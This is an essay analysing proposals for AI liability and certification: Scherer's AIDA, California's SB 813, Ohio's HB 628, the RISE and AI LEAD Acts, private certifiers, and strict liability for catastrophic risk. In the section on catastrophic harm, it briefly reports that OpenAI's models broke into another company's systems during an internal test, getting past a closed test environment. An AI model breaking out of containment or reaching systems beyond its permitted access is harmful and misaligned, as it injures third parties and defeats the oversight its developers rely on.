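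AIDA would do somewhat better, because its strict liability extends to operators. An American hospital that ran an uncertified Chinese model would be liable for the injuries the model caused, so it would have a reason to choose a certified one. The hospital would struggle to get the free model certified itself, since the Agency would want source code and test records that only the developer holds. AIDA could therefore discourage businesses from using such models even where it could not be enforced against their developers. It would have no effect on criminals, who do not expect to be sued, and little effect on hobbyists with no money.

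Scherer conceded part of this in Atlanta. When asked about systems that other countries might perfect and Americans then import, he agreed that no single country could easily "ring-fence" the risk, and said he found such problems easier to identify than to solve.

### Can anyone certify a system that nobody can predict?

Danaher's other objection was that the Agency's staff could hardly foresee what an AI's designers could not. This objection applies whoever the developer is. Tutt, like Scherer, responds by pointing to medicines, where trials can measure what happens to patients even when nobody fully understands how a drug works.

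A regulator could likewise measure how often an AI system fails without being able to explain each failure. This is a good answer for a system with one defined task and failures that testers can count.

Even then, it may take a great deal of testing. Consider Tutt's standard of 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, a car with exactly that rate has a 5% chance of driving about 265 million miles without a fatal accident:

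*e*^(−1.13 × 2.65) ≈ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that they meet the standard, the cars would have to cover 265 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve years. Simulated tests would be faster, but the regulator would have to trust that the simulation resembled real roads.

The calculation also holds only if the software stays the same throughout the test. A pill sold in a pharmacy has the same composition as the one that passed the trial, but a driving program may change hundreds of times during its test. Companies would never finish if every update restarted the count, but if no update did, the certificate would cover a program that nobody used any more. AIDA's shorter review for new versions would help only if the Agency could tell which changes mattered, and small changes to a learning system can have effects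 that are hard to trace.

General-purpose models are even harder to assess, because testers do not know what people will use them for and a regulator cannot list every possible harm in advance. AI Now concluded that FDA-style review suits a finished application, such as a tool for reading X-rays, but that the general model underneath may present an "intractable" problem. It suggested that banking rules, which deal with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for general models. AIDA could accommodate this distinction, because its Agency may certify a system for particular settings only. The Agency could usefully certify the X-ray tool, but no one could test the underlying model enough to certify it as safe in general.

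Fuller documentation would help a little. AI Now says developers must at minimum document their general models, including the training data, because otherwise nobody can properly evaluate the applications built on them. AIDA requires technical information only from the applicant, and the maker of an X-ray tool may know little about the model it is built on. Even complete records would not be enough to predict what the model will do.

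Some standards are also hard to measure. Thierer and Chilson point out that an algorithm has to trade privacy, safety and accuracy against one another, and no scientific test shows how to rank them. Financial rules forbid some high-pressure sales tactics and require that an investment suit the customer, and Scopino expected an agency to find it hard to certify that a program would obey them. The Agency could publish its own ranking of privacy, safety and accuracy and test systems against it, but certification would then depend on a value judgement, and Scherer wanted to leave such judgements to legislators.

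Certifying an unsafe system would be especially harmful under AIDA, because people injured by it would lose strict liability. An approval system need not limit liability in this way. Drug companies can still be sued over products the FDA has approved, although Tutt expected AI companies to want federal approval to protect them from some liability.

### When the harm could be catastrophic

Danaher thought that anyone who saw AI as an existential threat would see little value in AIDA. Scherer came close to agreeing when he allowed that a catastrophic risk might make drug-style approval necessary. He gave the point only one sentence, but such a risk weakens the case for AIDA in two ways. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a disaster ten times as bad costs its owners no more. The argument that AIDA makes officials'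 mistakes less serious also fails here, because a company that wrongly trusts its own system could not pay for the harm.

But approval before sale might come too late as well. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test, so a rule about sales would not have applied. AIDA's testing rules might have prevented the break-in if OpenAI had followed them and the closed test environment had contained the models. Otherwise, the rules would have affected only who paid for the damage.

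The government could step in earlier. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that AI Now quotes, describes a rule under which a company would need a government licence to deploy one of the most advanced models widely, and potentially to develop it. Licensing development would be harder than certifying a finished model, because the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. The simplest test is how much computing power the company plans to use. President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of this kind, 10^26 operations, for closer scrutiny. AI Now objected that the threshold exempted every model then in operation and took no account of how people would use them. A lower threshold would answer the first objection. To answer the second, the regulator would have to predict from earlier models what the new one could do, and decide how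 much uncertainty justified stopping work that might prove harmless.

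## Whether easier liability rules are a good reward for certification

Protection from lawsuits is worth only as much as the lawsuits would have cost. AIDA makes this protection more valuable by making liability harsher for companies without a certificate. The uncertified forklift company expects to pay $100,000 a year, and a certificate would reduce that to the $30,000 it would owe for negligence. Several later bills instead keep ordinary liability as the default and reduce it for companies that qualify.

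If ordinary law already required proof of negligence and a certificate blocked almost every claim, the forklift company would pay $30,000 without the certificate and nearly nothing with it. Certification would save it about $30,000, less than half of the $70,000 it saves under AIDA, and victims would lose money they could have recovered under existing law. Under AIDA, most of the incentive to certify comes from new liability for companies that don't.

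AI companies may face little risk of liability under ordinary American law. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) notes that courts usually treat standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. Makers of self-driving vehicles had also escaped liability in most crash cases before August 2025, when a jury for the first time held a manufacturer, Tesla, partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system. A company that rarely loses in court has little reason to hand over its code in exchange for protection from liability, which is a good argument for raising liability first, as AIDA does.

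### What the later bills offer

California's SB 813 originally offered a much larger reward for certification than AIDA did. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains, the state attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer and the companies that used it could have raised the certificate as a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

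In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a weaker reward. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, unless the victim produced evidence that it hadn't. This was worth little, because a victim suing for negligence needs such evidence anyway. If the presumption reduced the share of accidents in which victims win from 30% to 27%, the forklift company would save $3,000 a year.

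By January 2026, the summary of the bill in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the reward, and the trade group TechNet objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives." Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a company, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit might even help the victim if it found a danger that the company then ignored.

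Ohio's HB 628 includes the reward that California dropped. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the attorney general would license private verifiers, and courts would presume that the developer or user of a verified system was not liable for injury or property damage. Victims could rebut the presumption. A House committee held hearings in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*, 2026), and in July TechNet still described the bill as a proposal.

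The *RISE Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate that June, would give developers immunity without certification. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape its product's behaviour and a description of the product's training data, tests and limitations. It could withhold only trade secrets that have no bearing on safety. The immunity would cover errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client, but not recklessness or wilful misconduct.

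The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, offers no reward for certification. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous. Compliance with safety regulations would count in a developer's favour but would not defeat a claim. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors," which partly addresses Scherer's worry about systems that surprise their makers. But victims who blame the design must usually show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it.

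The enacted text of SB 813 and the two federal bills do not mention Scherer, so their similarities to AIDA are not evidence that his proposal influenced them.

| Scheme | Who checks the system | What a qualifying company earns | If a company stays out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | A federal agency | Liability only for negligence | Strict liability | Academic proposal |
| SB 813 as introduced | Private certifiers | A defence to all but intentional misconduct | Ordinary law | Dropped by amendment |
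| SB 813 as enacted | Private verifiers | A court may take the audit into account | Ordinary law | Signed in September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Private verifiers | A rebuttable presumption against liability | Ordinary law | Committee hearings in March 2026 |
| RISE Act | Nobody | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless reckless or wilful | Ordinary law | In a Senate committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Nobody | Nothing | The same new liability as everyone else | In a Senate committee |

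PolicySoup's trackers, *RISE Act of 2025* and *AI LEAD Act*, show no progress beyond committee for either bill, and both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The next Congress may be more interested in raising liability. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation on company liability. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have already introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). If Congress raised liability in general, it could offer lower liability in return for certification, as in AIDA.

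### Private certifiers

Scherer wanted a public agency to issue the certificates. The best-developed case for private certifiers is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It proposes that governments set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and they could afford specialists who would not work for a government salary. Officials would need to check only whether each regulator's clients met the target.

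This addresses two of Scherer's own worries about agencies: that they cannot match private pay and that their rules go out of date. It works best where harm is frequent, because officials can compare the crash rates of two regulators' clients but cannot wait for several catastrophes to learn which regulator is better at preventing them.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme would require companies to hire a regulator, so it doesn't need a liability reward. Some legislators have taken the same approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring annual audits of such developers if their revenue exceeds $500 million.

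The main objection to private certifiers is that the companies they judge are also their customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lower their standards to win business. SB 813's original safeguards were weak. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and one that did its job badly would have risked only losing its designation. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier but could not have changed its plan. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of bodies were qualified.

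The enacted version is better. It lets verifiers charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the state must have procedures for suspending verifiers that have conflicts of interest or fall short of professional standards. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, have argued that auditors should also face legal consequences for their own negligence. A certifier that had to pay part of the damages after a careless approval would have good reason to refuse doubtful systems, if it had enough money to pay.

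Another option is an industry body under federal oversight, which Google proposed in July 2026. A single body would not lose customers to a laxer competitor. But the industry would help judge itself, so the protection would depend on how firmly the federal government supervised the body.

### What victims lose

The California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the effect of the original SB 813 with a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its fleet of self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The committee added that companies would have had a reason not to examine certified systems, since what they did not know could not be used to prove intent.

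AIDA largely avoids this problem. The family could sue the fleet company for negligence, and the company's knowledge of the danger would be strong evidence against it. Certified companies would still have to take reasonable care, so certification would be less likely to become what the committee called a "check-the-box" exercise. A complete shield would also protect a company that stopped looking for new dangers once it had its certificate.

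Defenders of liability shields can narrow them, as the RISE Act does. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, stresses in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would remain responsible for checking an AI system's output. If a diagnostic tool misreads a scan and a doctor carelessly accepts the result, the patient can sue the doctor. But if the doctor acted reasonably, the patient may recover nothing, even when the developer was careless. A developer that discovers a new type of failure would have 30 days to update its documents and would normally keep its immunity for injuries during that time. Publishing these documents would help doctors choose tools, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to fix faulty ones.

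Illinois's SB 3444 would extend liability protection to the largest harms. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer of an advanced model would not be liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided the developer met certain conditions. OpenAI backed the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Such protection weakens developers' incentive to prevent the largest harms, where that incentive is already weakest because bankruptcy limits how much they would pay.

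Academics and other experts who supported SB 813 argued that AI changes so fast that traditional agencies struggle to regulate it, and that trust and legal clarity would help the technology spread. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts already consider whether a company followed good standards when deciding whether it was careless. A company that meets a certifier's standards will therefore have a persuasive defence without any new rule if those standards are good, and should not have one if they are bad. This is a strong argument against a complete shield from liability, but a weaker one against AIDA, where certification removes a strict liability that ordinary law would not usually impose.

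The industry's reaction also casts doubt on the reward. Near-total immunity for companies was not enough to win over TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 813 in 2025 partly because its standards were vague and it kept the industry out of the certifying bodies. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the final law, which no longer included the immunity. That law requires little of developers, so OpenAI's support does not prove that companies would accept demanding certification without a reward.

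### Liability without certification

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would rely more heavily on liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting with explosives. Companies would then be strictly liable for the kinds of harm that make those activities dangerous, however careful they had been.

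The argument relies on developers knowing more about the risks than officials do, as Scherer also argued. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Courts deciding negligence cases also tend to ask whether a company took a specific precaution, such as another round of testing, and seldom whether it should have built the system. Strict liability makes the company itself consider whether to build the system at all.

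AIDA gives up this advantage whenever the Agency issues a certificate. Under strict liability for everyone, the forklift company would still expect to pay $100,000 a year, and it would save $10,000 a year by cutting its accidents by a tenth. With a certificate, it would save only $3,000 a year. Scherer would answer that an inspection can prevent a death, whereas damages only compensate for it afterwards. That is persuasive when the Agency can find dangers the company has missed or ignored. Otherwise, Weil's approach gives the company a better incentive.

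### Developers who cannot pay

Both approaches rely on the company being able to pay. Suppose that a developer with only $2 million in assets makes the forklift software, with the same 1% yearly chance of a $10 million accident. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so without a certificate it expects to pay 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. With a certificate it pays in only 30% of accidents, which lowers the expected payment to $6,000 a year. The certificate saves this developer $14,000 a year, compared with $70,000 for a company that could pay in full.

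If *A* stands for the company's assets, the earlier condition for applying becomes:

*C* < (1 − *q*) × *p* × min(*L*, *A*)

If certification cost $40,000 a year, a wealthy company would apply and a poorer one would not, even though the poorer company's software is just as dangerous and its victims are less likely to be fully compensated. AIDA's reward is therefore weakest for the companies that most need outside inspection.

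If no other company is liable, the fund for victims of insolvent companies would make certification better for victims as a group, though most of them would get nothing. Victims of the uncertified software collect $2 million after every accident, an average of $20,000 a year. Victims of the certified version collect in only 30% of accidents, but the fund raises each payment to the full $10 million, so their average is $30,000 a year. The fund does not restore the developer's incentive, because the developer still pays an average of only $6,000 a year.

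Joint and several liability can restore the incentive through the price of the software. After an accident with the uncertified version, the visitor could collect the missing $8 million from the warehouse that ran it. This adds $80,000 a year to the warehouse's expected liability. A careful warehouse could avoid that by buying certified software, so it should be willing to pay up to $80,000 a year more for it, enough to cover the developer's costs. Similarly, the AI LEAD Act allows the company using a system to be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, each company that contributed to the harm is liable only for its own share.

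This works if the warehouse understands the risk and has money of its own. A small warehouse may lack both the knowledge and the money, and in a catastrophe even a solvent one could pay only a fraction of the loss.

Compulsory insurance would affect the small developer directly. If the law required $10 million of cover, an insurer with accurate information would charge at least $100,000 a year for the uncertified software and $30,000 for the certified version, restoring the full $70,000 difference. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the software, and unlike a certifier that only collects fees, it would lose money if it were too lenient. But Scherer's doubts about insurance still apply, since insurers struggle to price new risks and to cover very large disasters.

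Weil proposes punitive damages, awards beyond the victim's loss, to deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a system with a one in 100,000 yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company could pay for only a hundredth of it, so its expected liability is $50,000. If the system also has a 1% yearly chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, a court could collect the missing $4.95 million a year by adding $495 million to the damages for each smaller accident. The company could afford that, and would have a reason to reduce the larger risk before a catastrophe.

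If such damages applied only to uncertified systems, they would make certification worth almost $5 million a year more to this company. They would not affect the $2 million developer, which the ordinary damages have already bankrupted. They also would not help with a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first. Courts would have to estimate a tiny probability from very little evidence. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. If the smaller accident cost $10 million, the award in this example would be almost fifty times the loss.

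### Evidence from other industries

No AI scheme has yet tested whether a liability reward makes companies seek certification or build safer systems. California removed the reward from SB 813 before passing it, and the RISE Act has not left committee. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected Ohio's bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term, so even if it passes, it might not produce useful data for years.

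The closest American precedent for AIDA's certificate is the SAFETY Act of 2002. Companies that sell anti-terrorism technology may apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which can limit their liability to a set amount of insurance and give the best-proven products a stronger defence. The department has approved hundreds of technologies, which shows that companies will submit to a federal review in return for protection. But they apply because a terrorist attack could bring ruinous claims, and an AI company that expects few lawsuits might not apply. Terrorist attacks are also rare, so it is hard to tell from the approvals whether the Act has made anyone safer.

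Research on other industries gives better evidence that the ability to pay matters. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond or other financial guarantee against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and pollution fell among those that remained. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) used 14 years of data on underground fuel tanks. When a state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance, the frequency of costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Both results favour adding compulsory insurance to AIDA, although insurers know far more about fuel tanks than about AI.

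Protection from lawsuits does not always make people careless. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), compared patients in the American military health system who could sue over negligent treatment with active-duty patients who could not. Immunity appeared to reduce spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. However, doctors can lose their licences, must meet professional standards, and see the patients they might injure. Few of those restraints apply to a software company, so the finding is a weak argument for shielding AI developers from negligence claims.
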